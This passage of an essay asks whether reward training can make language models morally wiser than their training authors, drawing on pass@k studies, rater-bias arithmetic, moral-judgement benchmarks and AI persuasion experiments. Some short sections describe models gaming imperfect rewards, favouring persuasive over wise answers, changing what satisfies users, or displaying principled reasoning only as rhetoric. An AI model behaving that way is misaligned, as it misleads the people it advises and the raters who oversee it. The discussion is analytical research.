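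Suppose β is 0.1 and the base model gives a wise answer with probability 0.001. The wise answer earns a reward of 1, and every other answer earns 0. Multiplying the wise answer's probability by exp(10), or about 22,000, gives 22, while the other answers keep their combined 0.999. Rescaling these values to sum to 1 raises the wise answer's probability from 0.1% to about 96%.

Training by reward can also lead a model to prefer a minority view that would lose a vote. In the earlier example of three authors who grew up with the same prejudice, the model gave the right answer to the tenth question a probability of 0.2, so at temperature 0 it always got that question wrong. With a reward of 1 for the right answer and 0 for the wrong one, the same training would raise that probability above 0.999.

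Both calculations assume that the reward identifies the wise answer. Suppose instead that human raters give the wise answer 0.9 and a merely persuasive answer 1. The persuasive answer is also more common to begin with.

| Answer | Probability before training | Reward | Probability after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wise | 0.1% | 0.9 | 3.5% |
| Persuasive | 1% | 1 | 96% |
| All others | 98.9% | 0 | 0.4% |

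The raters rated the wise answer nearly as highly as the persuasive one, but the model hardly ever gives it. If they had rated the two equally, the persuasive answer would still be ten times as common, as it was at the start. The two would be equally common only if the wise answer's reward were 0.23 higher than the persuasive one's, which is β times the natural logarithm of 10.

Training harder on the reward makes this worse. If β falls to 0.05, the wise answer's probability drops to about 1.3%. A small β helps when the reward scores the best answer highest, but a slight error in that ranking makes it harmful.

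### Whether reward training adds ability or brings it out

The formula multiplies the base model's probabilities, so an answer that starts with a probability of zero stays at zero. Language models give almost any text some tiny probability, but in practice an answer has to come up during training before it can be rewarded. Researchers disagree about how much this limits how far a trained model can move beyond its base model.

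Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this with a measure called pass@k. A model makes k attempts at a problem and passes if at least one is right. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, while pass@256 shows whether the model can solve the problem at all within a generous number of tries. The two can move in opposite directions, as in this invented example with two problems:

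| | Base model | After reward training |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of solving problem A in one attempt | 30% | 90% |
| Chance of solving problem B in one attempt | 2% | 0% |
| Average pass@1 | 16% | 45% |
| Average pass@256 | almost 100% | 50% |

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images, using models with up to 32 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. The reward-trained models solved more problems when given one attempt, but the base models solved more when given tens or hundreds. On one set of problems, the largest base model solved about 9% more within 128 attempts than its reward-trained counterpart. In a separate run, reward training raised the share of training problems solved in one attempt from 26.1% to 42.5% but lowered the share solved within 256 attempts.

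Lucky guesses do not seem to explain the base models' success. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest school-level problems that the models had solved. For 24 of the 25 that the base model had solved, it had produced at least one sound line of reasoning. The base models also assigned fairly high probability to the trained models' solutions, though that comparison used only two problems. The researchers concluded that the training they studied made good reasoning more frequent without creating new kinds of reasoning.

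They found that a model could gain abilities its base model lacked by imitating a stronger model's reasoning, a method called distillation. Imitation was better than training by reward for acquiring a new ability, provided that a teacher already had it. For questions that every author gets wrong, developers have no wiser teacher for the model to imitate.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) explains why reward training might get stuck. A common method draws a group of answers to each problem, scores each one 1 or 0, and calculates each answer's "advantage" by subtracting the group's average from its score and dividing by the standard deviation. If one answer in eight is right, that answer has an advantage of about 2.6 and the others about −0.4, so training makes the right one more likely. If all eight are wrong, every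 advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the reward. The wise answer with a probability of 0.001 would turn up in only about one in every 125 groups of eight.

To remedy this, Cai and colleagues found problems near or beyond the limit of what a model could solve in 256 attempts. They had a teacher write out reasoning for ten problems of each kind, trained the model on it, and then went back to reward training. After three rounds, the average share of problems solved within 256 attempts was 9.8 percentage points above the base models', whereas ordinary reward training had lowered it by 0.5 points. They also cite work in which longer, carefully controlled reward training expanded what a model could solve.

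### Old skills in new combinations

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* that a model can gain a new ability by combining abilities it already has. They made up functions that change a string of letters, for example by reversing or repeating it, and gave them meaningless names. A model first learned what each function did. The researchers then hid the definitions and used reinforcement learning to train the model on problems that applied one function to the result of another.

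The model learned to solve combinations it had never seen, including chains of more than two functions. According to a blog summary of the work, also called *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025), rewarding the model on single functions alone didn't teach it to combine them, but rewarding it on a small number of two-function problems did. Training the model to imitate its own successful attempts didn't have the same effect. This may be relevant to the experiment by Abreu and colleagues, in which a model trained by imitation knew nearly all the single facts but usually failed to combine them.

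The skill even carried over to a different task, combining given numbers to reach a target. The model needed no practice at combining numbers, but it had to know the basic operations already.

The pass@k results depended on how difficult the problems were. On the easiest problems, the base model caught up with the trained model when it had enough attempts, as Yue and colleagues would predict. On problems with three or more functions, the trained model stayed well ahead. Yuan and colleagues suggest that earlier studies missed the new skill because they tested models on tasks the base model could already do fairly well.

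Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman are more cautious in *Select and Improve* (2026). They gave a small model arithmetic problems in an unfamiliar number system. Some problems asked for the result of a series of steps, and others gave the result and asked for the starting number. Working forwards is natural for the first kind, and working backwards is natural for the second. Three copies of the model learned from worked examples. One saw only the forward method, one saw only the backward method, and one saw both used at random.

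All three copies solved about 80% of the easy problems. After reward training on harder ones, the forward copy levelled off at about 60% and the backward copy at about 50%. The copy that had seen both methods reached at least 95%, mainly because it learned which method suited which problem. Reward training also made the model better at carrying out the methods it knew, but the researchers never saw it invent a new one.

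If this holds more widely, a model needs to learn from varied writing before it is trained by reward. If it has learned from only one moral tradition, reward might make it more skilled at applying that tradition without leading it to the approach a hard question calls for. Writing from many traditions gives reward training more approaches to select from.

Other findings are mixed. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that a small model solved only after reward training, and found that the base model could solve all of them when allowed 64 attempts. By contrast, *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) found that a model learned during training to solve a fair number of the problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. It attributes the fall in pass@256 to overtraining, so a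 fall doesn't prove that the model has learned nothing new.

*Ring-Zero* (2026) tracked a trillion-parameter model. The share of problems it could solve within 1,024 attempts rose early in training and then levelled off, while its accuracy on a single attempt kept rising. The paper attributes the early rise to reasoning patterns already dormant in the base model, so here too, training partly brought out existing ability.

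Researchers have also examined the networks' internal workings. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identified 13 internal features linked to reasoning that had no detectable role early in training and a clear one by the end. By contrast, *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) found that training improved a model's answers without reshaping how it represented arithmetic errors.

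*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) suggests that both sides could be right about different things. Suppose a solution takes 200 steps and a model gets each one right with probability 0.9. The chance of a complete solution is about 1 in 1.4 billion, too low for any realistic number of attempts to produce one. If training on shorter problems raises the probability per step to 0.99, the chance of a complete solution rises to 13%. The model can now solve a problem it previously had almost no chance of solving, without having learned any new kind of step.

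The limit argument fails even if Yue and colleagues are entirely right, because they compare a trained model with its base model, not with the people who wrote the corpus. A base model can combine ideas in ways that no author did, and one such attempt in 256 may be better than anything on record. Reward training can then make the model produce such rare successes regularly. But the training needs a way to identify a success, and in these experiments a program did this by comparing each answer with a known solution or running it through tests.

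### Proofs that a program can check

Mathematics allows the same kind of check on much more open-ended work. DeepMind's AlphaProof first learned from about a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians. Silver and Sutton describe how it then generated a hundred million more with a system that checks each step. It became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for top school students. It also proved theorems in ways quite different from those of human mathematicians.

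Olympiad problems are new to the contestants, but their setters know the solutions, so AlphaProof's medal didn't show that it had surpassed all human mathematicians. AIs have since begun to produce new mathematics, as Yudkowsky and Soares reported in their later note. After a checker confirms a formal proof, people still have to make sure that the formal statement means what they intended. A mathematician has to check a proof written in ordinary prose, and may miss an error.

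These systems also combine several methods, so we can't tell from their results what reward achieves alone. AlphaProof started from human proofs and relied on a proof checker. Current language models also use broad predictive training, worked examples and long reasoning, and users can have them make many attempts.

The results in Go and mathematics show that a program can surpass the people whose knowledge it started from. But a wise answer is not as easy to recognize as a win in Go or a valid proof.

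### People who recognize better answers than they can give

If there is no agreed way to test answers to a question, nobody can write a program that reliably rewards the right one. Developers who want to train a model to be wise must therefore use a substitute, usually human ratings.

Silver and Sutton object that experts rate an AI's answers before anyone has seen the consequences. They say this usually puts "an impenetrable ceiling" on performance, because the AI can't discover better strategies that the raters fail to appreciate.

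This ceiling may be well above what the raters could write themselves. People often recognize a good answer that they couldn't have produced, which Cunningham attributes to tacit knowledge. He points out that a model learns from the answers people give when it imitates them, but from how they judge answers when it is trained on their ratings. He compares this with memory, where people are much better at recognizing a word they have seen before than at recalling it.

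Suppose Willa can only write average letters to her quarrelling children, but can always tell which of two letters is better. She could find the best of 100 drafts in 99 comparisons. A model trained on many such choices could learn to write letters like the best one on the first try. Its letters would be better than hers, although all the guidance came from her.

Early evidence came from Stiennon and colleagues, who trained a model on people's ratings of summaries. People preferred its summaries to human-written ones 70% of the time. Cunningham cautions that the comparison may have been unfair, because the raters had explicit criteria and it was unclear whether the human writers had been aiming at the same ones. Lee and colleagues later reported that people preferred a model's summaries to human-written ones 80% of the time when it was trained on human ratings and 79% when it was trained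 on another AI's ratings.

People rating moral advice can compare it only with their own judgement, whereas they can check a summary against the original text. Their judgement may still be enough to train a model to give better advice than they would have given. Willa might never think of paying her daughter now for the years of nursing, but she might see at once that this is better than an unequal will.

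Raters fail to recognize a better answer when it sounds wrong to them. Suppose developers in 1738 had asked slaveholding ministers to rate answers about slavery. The base model gives Benjamin Lay's answer a probability of 1% and the conventional answer 99%. The ministers rate Lay's answer 0.2 and the conventional one 0.8. With β at 0.1, the probability of Lay's answer falls from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 40,000. Reward training nearly erases a view that imitation preserved in proportion to how often people expressed it.

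Adding more raters helps only as much as adding more authors does. A prejudice that the raters share remains in their average score, and the exponential then magnifies it. A persuasive style could have the same effect if it misleads most raters.

Developers could get better ratings by giving raters the relevant facts, a week to think, and the best arguments on each side, and by choosing raters with nothing to gain from the answer. A reward model trained on these slower verdicts might learn to predict how someone would judge an answer after thinking it over. It could then score millions of answers that nobody has time to consider. The reward would be closer to an idealized reflector's verdict than a rater's first impression is, and the model would still benefit from Cunningham's gap between recognizing and producing. However, the ministers might not have changed their minds even after a week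 with the best arguments of 1738.

### Rewarding advice by its consequences

Silver and Sutton prefer "grounded" rewards, which come from the effects of an action. They contrast an expert who judges a cake recipe by reading it with a person who eats the cake and reports how it tasted. People can supply grounded rewards as long as they report consequences. Other grounded rewards include exam results for a tutor, and heart rate, sleep and activity for a health assistant.

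The user would still choose the goal. A separate network would turn a request such as "improve my fitness" into a combination of signals, and adjust the combination if the user was dissatisfied. Silver and Sutton hope that a little human guidance could direct a lot of learning this way.

A grounded reward for advice would depend on how things turned out. Developers would ask the family five years later whether they were still on speaking terms, instead of asking Willa whether the advice about the house sounds sensible. This could teach a model much practical wisdom, because it could learn from the outcomes of far more decisions than any adviser has followed up. It might learn that some cold-sounding advice keeps many families together, or that a popular compromise usually ends badly.

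However, such feedback is slow, and nobody sees what would have happened if Willa had decided differently. A child's illness or a rise in house prices may affect the outcome more than the advice did. A model might learn to simulate the consequences, as Silver and Sutton propose for planning, but it would need reliable feedback to correct the simulation.

Advice can also change the person who later reports on it. If an adviser persuades a man to give up his friends for a strict spiritual life, he may be delighted five years later. His satisfaction could mean that he has found a better life or that he no longer remembers what he valued in the old one. Carlsmith raises this problem with an imaginary novel that converts altruists into egoists who are glad they read it. A model rewarded for people's later satisfaction could learn to increase it by changing what satisfies them.

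Training by reward also requires somebody to decide whose experience counts. A model advising a plantation owner in 1738 could have received accurate reports of his profits and contentment, and learned to increase both. The suffering of the people he enslaved was an equally real consequence, but the reward would have included it only if the designers had thought it mattered. An experiment can show that a practice causes suffering, but somebody still has to judge how much that suffering counts against other things.

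### Whether skill at checkable tasks spreads to judgement

Perhaps a model can become wiser without being rewarded for wisdom directly. A model trained on mathematics and programming might learn to check its assumptions and to go back when a line of thought fails, and these habits could also help with a family quarrel. They resemble some of the metacognitive strategies that Johnson and colleagues consider central to wisdom.

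Sutskever has given reasons for doubt. In 2025 he told Patel, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, that AI models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He described asking a model to fix an error in a program. The model introduces a second error and, when told about that one, brings back the first. Yet such models did very well on difficult tests.

Sutskever offered two explanations. Reward training may make models too narrowly focused, or developers may choose training tasks that resemble the tests they want their models to do well on, so the scores overstate what the models can do elsewhere. He compared models to a more extreme version of a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best. Another student practises for 100 hours and does nearly as well. He and Patel agreed that the second student would probably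 have the better career.

Sutskever also recalled reading about a man who lost his emotions through brain damage. The man could still talk well and solve small puzzles, but he took hours to choose his socks and made very bad financial decisions. Sutskever suggested that emotions may act as a value function, which estimates how well things are going before the final result is known. A chess player who loses a piece, for example, knows at once that something has gone wrong. Sutskever thought a model might acquire something like this from human writing, but he wasn't sure.

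If he is right about the man, a person can lose good judgement and still be able to solve puzzles, so training in puzzles need not produce good judgement. A model can learn from a wrong answer in mathematics because the answer eventually gets a low score. Someone deciding whether to leave a marriage may never get a final score, and has to rely on a sense of how things are going. His complaints about programming concerned the models of 2025, and newer ones may make fewer such mistakes.

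Experiments on narrower skills show that what a model learns by reward can transfer to other tasks, but not reliably. *OMEGA* (2025) trained models by reward on separate mathematical skills. The models often scored above 69% on each skill alone, but usually failed when a problem required two together. When a problem needed a new kind of strategy, accuracy stayed near zero in most settings. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that practice on combined tasks also improved the separate skills, but that training only on those skills might not be enough for the combined tasks.

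Yuan and colleagues' result is more encouraging, since their model learned the skill of combining on strings of letters and then applied it to arithmetic. A model might similarly learn to give advice by learning from mathematics how to connect many considerations, and from human writing what gratitude and resentment are like. But the letter tasks and arithmetic both have answers that can be checked, so they are much more alike than mathematics and a family quarrel.

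Some habits that are rewarded in mathematics could also make a model's advice worse. A model rewarded only for correct final answers gains nothing by saying that a question has no single answer, so it may learn to pick one and defend it. It would then confidently recommend one career to someone choosing between two equally reasonable ones, when a wiser adviser would have told her that either choice was sound.

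## What tests of moral judgement show

Nobody can write a program that checks moral advice the way programs check proofs, so most researchers who test a model's moral judgement compare its answers with people's or ask people which answers they prefer.

### Advice compared with a newspaper ethicist's

The New York Times column The Ethicist prints readers' moral dilemmas with advice from the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025), in *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, had people judge his advice alongside advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o, and they rated GPT-4o's as slightly more trustworthy and correct. But Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, point out that GPT-4o's training data may have included some of the columns.

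To avoid this problem, Meincke and colleagues used 20 dilemmas that the newspaper published after GPT-4, the model they tested, was released. They showed GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies so that it would write in a similar style. The judges were 17 scholars and clergy, 69 business students and 100 members of the public, and none knew who had written what. Some rated single pieces of advice from 1 to 7. GPT-4's advice scored 0.11 points higher than Appiah's, a difference that chance could easily explain. Others chose between the two writers' answers to the same dilemma and picked GPT-4's 57% of the time. The scholars and clergy picked it 55.5% of the time, but only 11 of them made these choices, so their preference could also be due to chance.

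A second experiment, with 642 people, tested whether knowing the source mattered. One group read only the dilemmas and preferred to get advice from an AI rather than a human expert 27.4% of the time. The other two groups read the expert's answer and GPT-4's, then picked the more useful one. They picked GPT-4's 46.8% of the time when labels showed the source and 53.7% without labels. Both groups read the same advice, so the labels alone changed some people's judgements of it.

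These judges found GPT-4 about as useful as one respected philosopher. That is consistent with premise 2 of the limit argument, which is only that a model cannot do better than its wisest author. Even a clear win over Appiah would show only that the model had outdone one good author. Meincke and colleagues also note that their judges rated the substance of the advice and the quality of the writing together.

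Writing style may strongly affect how people rate moral judgements. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) asked 299 American adults to rate moral evaluations without knowing whether GPT-4 or a university student had written them. The adults thought GPT-4's were more intelligent and trustworthy. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes this preference to style.

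### Considerations that philosophers left out

MoReBench, a test from 2025, scores analyses of moral dilemmas on what they contain instead of how much people like them. For each dilemma, professional philosophers wrote a checklist of what a good analysis should include. Leading models earned only about 60–75% of the available marks. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) argues that comparing the models' answers with these checklists is unfair, because the philosophers were listing considerations while the models were writing ordinary answers, which seldom mention everything relevant.

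Zhu and Lazar therefore had models write checklists too. On 100 dilemmas, the checklists from three leading models covered 84–89% of what the philosophers had listed, according to another language model that marked them. Checklists from four much smaller models covered 81–86%, although those models' ordinary answers had scored only 54–58%.

Next, the researchers looked for points that appeared in only one of the two checklists. They compared 11 models with the philosophers on the 100 dilemmas where the philosophers seemed to have the most points of their own. A point counted only if both a measure of textual similarity and GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, found no match for it in the other checklist. This left 5,748 points raised only by the models and 2,542 raised only by the philosophers. These are totals over all 11 models, so a philosopher's point that every model missed counts 11 times. On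 average, each model raised about 5.2 points that the philosophers had not, and missed about 2.3 of theirs, per dilemma.

Many of the models' extra points were about how to carry out the analysis. The main categories were:

| Kind of point | Only philosophers | Only models |
|---|---|---|
| Consequences, harm or benefit | 917 | 878 |
| Duties, rights or autonomy | 237 | 397 |
| Obligations and limits of a role | 176 | 173 |
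| Practical wisdom or framing | 542 | 2,559 |
| Humility about what one knows | 285 | 829 |

The first three rows cover most of what would count for or against an action, and their totals are close, at 1,448 for the models and 1,330 for the philosophers. Most of the models' lead comes from the last two rows, which include advice such as separating facts from assumptions and presenting both sides fairly. Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that some people would not count such advice as moral considerations, but it resembles the metacognitive strategies that Johnson and colleagues consider central to wisdom. However, a model that puts "separate facts from assumptions" on a checklist may still fail to do this in its own reasoning.

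GPT-5.4 had the largest lead of the 11 models, with 741 points of its own against 167 for the philosophers, but it was also a judge. Its checklists may have been the richest, or it may have been better at detecting what was distinctive about its own points.

Zhu and Lazar also had GPT-5.4 look for criteria in the philosophers' checklists that were too specific. It rewrote 44% of them, which raised the average score for the models' original answers from 70.9% to 89.3%. This suggests that strict wording had made the models look worse than they were. But on the revised test, a model with only 4 billion parameters scored 89%, almost as high as GPT-5.4. Either small models are about as good at moral analysis as large ones, or the test is now too easy to show the difference.

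The results show that a model can bring more considerations to a case than the philosophers who wrote its checklist. They don't show that it can go beyond everything people have written about similar cases. A point the philosophers left out may well be in a book the model was trained on, so the models may have been combining what many authors know. Listing considerations is also not the same as weighing them. An adviser who gave Willa 40 things to think about before she divided up her house would not yet have told her what to do. Zhu and Lazar say that checklists cannot properly test whether a final recommendation is reasonable and follows from the analysis.

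### When a small change of wording changes the meaning

In 2023, Dillion and colleagues reported that GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 short moral scenarios almost matched people's, with a correlation of 0.95, where 1 is perfect. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, suspected that this was because the scenarios resembled the model's training text. They changed the meaning of 30 of the scenarios by replacing a few words in each. They then had 374 Americans rate either the original or the reworded versions, from −4 for extremely unethical to +4 for extremely ethical. Four language models rated both.

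| Change to the scenario | People's average rating | GPT-4o-mini's average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting off an elder's beard to "shame" him becomes to "shave" him | −2.94 → 0.48 | −3.90 → −3.82 |
| Campaigning to release "wrongfully" convicted prisoners becomes "rightfully" | 2.60 → −1.35 | 3.86 → 3.81 |
| Setting traps to kill "stray cats" becomes "rats" | −2.78 → 1.24 | −3.96 → −1.59 |

Every model's ratings correlated with people's at 0.97 or higher on the original scenarios, but at only 0.46 to 0.64 on the reworded ones. The rewording changed people's ratings by 2.2 points on average, but the models' by only 0.4 to 1.25. CENTAUR, one of the four models, did no better than the model it was based on, even though its developers had trained it on about 10 million responses from psychology experiments to predict human behaviour.

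A model that disagrees with people could in principle have better judgement than they do. Someone might have good reasons for wanting to release even rightfully convicted prisoners. But a model that gives both campaigns nearly the same rating, and rates shaving a man almost as harshly as humiliating him, has probably failed to account for the changed word. We can recognize this as a mistake without being especially wise ourselves. The experiment shows that a model can match people almost perfectly on familiar cases and then fail on slightly different ones, though all four models are now old and newer ones may not make such mistakes.

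Two sets of ratings can also correlate highly while differing greatly. If people rate three actions −2, 0 and 2, and a model rates them −4, 0 and 4, the correlation is 1. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes an experiment in which two OpenAI models predicted how people would rate 60 situations. The predictions correlated highly with the average ratings of 940 people but clearly differed from them in 52 situations. The predicted ratings tended to be more favourable than people's for good and neutral actions, and less favourable for bad ones.

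These tests give the highest score to a model that agrees with the average person. A model that answered as someone would after ideal reflection would lose marks on every question the average person gets wrong. So even a perfect score would not show whether a model can be wiser than the people whose writing it learned from.

### Whether mature reasons are only learned rhetoric

The psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg sorted the reasons people give for moral choices into six stages. In his best-known dilemma, a man named Heinz has to decide whether to steal a drug that his dying wife needs but he cannot afford. Someone who says Heinz should not steal because he would go to prison is reasoning at stage 1. Appeals to law and social order belong to stage 4, and appeals to principles such as a universal right to life belong to stages 5 and 6.

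Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, gave this dilemma and five others to 13 models and collected more than 600 responses. Language models then sorted the responses by stage, placing 86% at stages 5 and 6, where about 20% of people fall, and 10% at stage 4, where about half do. The tested model's size and the way the researchers asked the question made little difference.

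This could mean that the models reason better than most adults, but Kasat and colleagues suspect that they have only learned to talk like mature reasoners, a pattern the researchers call "moral ventriloquism". The distribution of stages cannot show which explanation is right, because a model that was wiser than most adults would also have a different distribution from theirs. Kasat and colleagues also found it suspicious that each model's responses stayed at nearly the same stage across all six dilemmas. But a wise person might also stay at one stage, appealing to principles every time while recognising that stealing a drug and breaking a promise call for different ones.

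There are other reasons to doubt the stage scores. The Heinz dilemma has been in psychology textbooks for decades, often with sample answers for each stage, so a model could have learned what a stage 6 answer looks like. Kasat and colleagues acknowledge that the language of Kohlberg's highest stages resembles what developers reward, and that language models acting as judges may rate it too highly. No human checked the classifications.

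The paper's best evidence for ventriloquism is that some models gave reasons typical of a high Kohlberg stage for choices that fitted a lower one. Such a mismatch may mean that the reasons are only for show. However, Kohlberg classified people by their reasons rather than their choices, because two people at the same stage can choose differently, so assigning a stage to a choice is questionable.

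*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) used short scenarios about care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity to find a direction for each concern in the internal states of 14 models. The directions matched how people had labelled the moral concerns in Reddit posts. Adding one of these directions to a model's internal state predictably changed the model's moral answers.

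The base models already had this structure, so they must have learned it from predicting text. This counts against the idea that models learn only moral vocabulary. The models learned how people divide up moral concerns. That could help them predict how someone would react to a case, but it does not show that they can reach better verdicts than people do.

### How a judge could recognize better judgement than her own

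Suppose Willa tests advisers by asking them yes-or-no questions and counting how often they agree with her. She is right 80% of the time, but she doesn't know which of her answers are wrong. If an adviser is right with probability a, and its mistakes are independent of hers, the probability that they agree is

0.8a + 0.2(1 − a) = 0.2 + 0.6a

The first term covers questions that both get right, and the second covers questions that both get wrong.

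| Adviser | How often it is right | How often it agrees with Willa |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, as good as Willa | 80% | 68% |
| Independent, better than Willa | 95% | 77% |
| Always right | 100% | 80% |
| Copies Willa | 80% | 100% |

So Willa can identify advisers that are wiser than she is, as long as their mistakes are independent of hers. The more often an independent adviser is right, the more often it agrees with her, as it would with any judge who is right more than half the time. But the adviser that copies her mistakes scores higher than the one that is always right.

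A language model's mistakes are unlikely to be independent of its judges' mistakes, because it learned from the writing, and often the ratings, of similar people. The test also fails on questions that most people get wrong, which are the questions on which the limit argument most needs testing. If Willa is right only 20% of the time on such questions, the probability that an independent adviser agrees with her becomes 0.8 − 0.6a, so a more accurate adviser scores lower.

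Expert judges would help if they made fewer mistakes, but they would not remove the problem. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* discusses MedEthEx, an early program that learned medical ethics from a professional ethicist. The ethicist rated how strongly each possible response to a case served or violated four duties, including respect for the patient's autonomy, and said which response was right. The program could learn from only one ethicist at a time, because it had no way to handle two who disagreed. Even if it had worked perfectly, it would only have predicted what that ethicist would say, and medical ethicists disagree about general principles as well as particular cases.

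Johnson and colleagues suggest judging the reasoning instead of the verdict. In existing psychological tests of wise reasoning, people read about a social dilemma and reflect on what should happen next, and raters score the reflections on preset criteria. Models could take similar tests, with new dilemmas because the published ones are probably in their training data. Raters may be able to recognize humility or attention to other people's interests even when they don't know the right answer. But a model could learn to display these qualities without using them, as Kasat and colleagues suspect models already do with moral principles. Johnson and colleagues conclude that advance testing can never be enough, and that society should give AI a role in real decisions only gradually.

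A judge can also change her mind. Willa might reject an answer at first, then read the reasons for it and see that it was better than her own. People often recognize superior judgement this way. This method is reliable only if good reasons are more likely than bad ones to change the judge's mind.

### Why persuasion is weak evidence of wisdom

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI can change people's minds. In most of the experiments, people rated their agreement with a position on a UK political or social issue from 0 to 100. They then had a text conversation with a person or an AI who tried to persuade them, and rated the position again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, were paid to research them, and could win cash prizes of up to £1,000.

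The debaters raised agreement by 8.3 points more than a conversation about a neutral topic did, and the AI raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. The AI persuaded 48% of the people who had initially opposed the position, compared with 24–34% for the groups of human persuaders. In another experiment, it was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate to Save the Children.

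The AI's success seems to have depended heavily on how much it could write. Its replies averaged 294 words and came almost immediately, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. Hackenburg and colleagues then brought most of the debaters back for about eight hours of coaching, with a tool that let them practise against the AI, review their earlier conversations and see what the AI would have said in their place. The researchers also limited one version of the AI to human speed and length. The unlimited AI still beat the coached debaters by 4.1 points, but the limited version tied with them. The AI's advantage over human persuaders was also larger among people who knew less about the issue.

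More information can be a good reason to change one's mind, so these people were not necessarily fooled. But the researchers had chosen the AI's position in advance, and it would have argued for that position whether or not it was right. If an AI persuades 48% of opponents whether its position is right or wrong, then persuading someone is no evidence for the position. If it persuaded 48% when right but only 24% when wrong, each person it persuaded would double the odds that the position was right, provided that people decided independently. Researchers could measure both rates on factual questions with known answers, but not on disputed moral questions.

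If people rate a model's moral advice above a philosopher's, the advice may be wiser, or the model may just be more persuasive. Researchers could reduce this ambiguity by limiting both answers to the same length and having a second AI argue against each one before the judges decide. They could also ask the judges again a month later. But the judges could still miss a mistake that already seems natural to them.

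### Models that have read only the past

A more direct test would be to train a model only on text written before some date, then ask it about moral questions on which opinion later changed. If a model trained on English writing up to 1738 concluded that slavery was wrong, although many of the writers it learned from defended or accepted it, that would be evidence that a model can get past moral errors common in its training text.

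Qiu and colleagues came close to this in *ProgressGym* (2024), which includes models adapted to the writing of different centuries. One of its tasks is to predict how values will change. But the researchers started from Llama 3, which Meta had already trained on a great deal of modern text. If one of their models gives an enlightened answer about the past, it may come from that earlier training.

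A clean test would require a model trained from scratch on text from before 1738. Its developers would have to remove misdated text and modern introductions to old books. They also could not teach the model to answer questions using modern people's ratings or examples written by a modern AI, because these would bring in modern values. Far less text survives from before 1738 than current models learn from, so poor answers might result from a lack of data.

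If the researchers asked only about customs that people later abandoned, a model could get a perfect score by condemning every custom of its time. So they would also need to include customs that people still think are right and proposed reforms that turned out badly.

Even if the model condemned slavery, it would only have matched Benjamin Lay, whose book against slaveholders was already in print. To refute the stricter reading of premise 2, it would have to give a better answer than any author in its corpus. Such cases are hard to find, because someone has usually argued for a moral reform long before most people accept it. Unpublished manuscripts might provide some. In about 1785, the philosopher Jeremy Bentham wrote an essay arguing that sex between men should not be a crime, but it was not published until the twentieth century. If a model trained only on books printed by 1785 reached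 the same conclusion by a similar argument, it could not have copied Bentham, though researchers would still have to check that nobody else had published the argument.

The researchers could also use the same model to test which methods best help it judge more wisely than its authors. They could compare its most probable answer with its answer after long reasoning, or with what it writes when the prompt describes someone who has heard from everyone affected. If the model defended slavery at first but condemned it after reasoning about its own principles, that would be evidence that more reasoning can correct an error most of its authors shared.

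### Whether later opinion is the right standard

This test works only if later moral views are better than earlier ones. Suppose researchers trained a model on text up to 1880 and scored it against views common among educated Americans in the 1920s. The model would gain marks for supporting the compulsory sterilization of people whom officials considered unfit, though it would lose marks for the same answer if scored against the views of 2026.

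Wars, new laws and economic interests can change moral opinion, as can better arguments. A model might predict that falling profits will turn people against a practice, without having any reason to think the practice wrong. Such a model could forecast opinion well without being a good judge of what is right. Asking the model what is right, instead of what people will believe, and examining its reasons would help to separate these abilities.

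When we score the model against present-day opinion, we are also like Willa, because we don't know which of our own answers are wrong. If the model of 1738 had reached a conclusion that an idealized reflector would share but most people in 2026 still reject, we would mark it wrong. Johnson and colleagues doubt whether today's values are the right ones, and their doubt applies to this test as much as to building those values into an AI.

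Still, some changes of opinion are much better supported than others. People who condemn slavery today can read accounts by those who suffered it, which hardly anyone could do in 1738. People with very different interests and backgrounds also agree that it was wrong. Researchers could limit the test to changes with this kind of support, but they would have to make a moral judgement about what support is good enough.

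A sceptic who thinks all moral change is just a change of fashion can't use that view to defend the limit argument, which depends on some authors being wiser than others. If the sceptic is right, a historical model could never show that it was wiser than its authors, but no author's moral judgement could be better than another's either.
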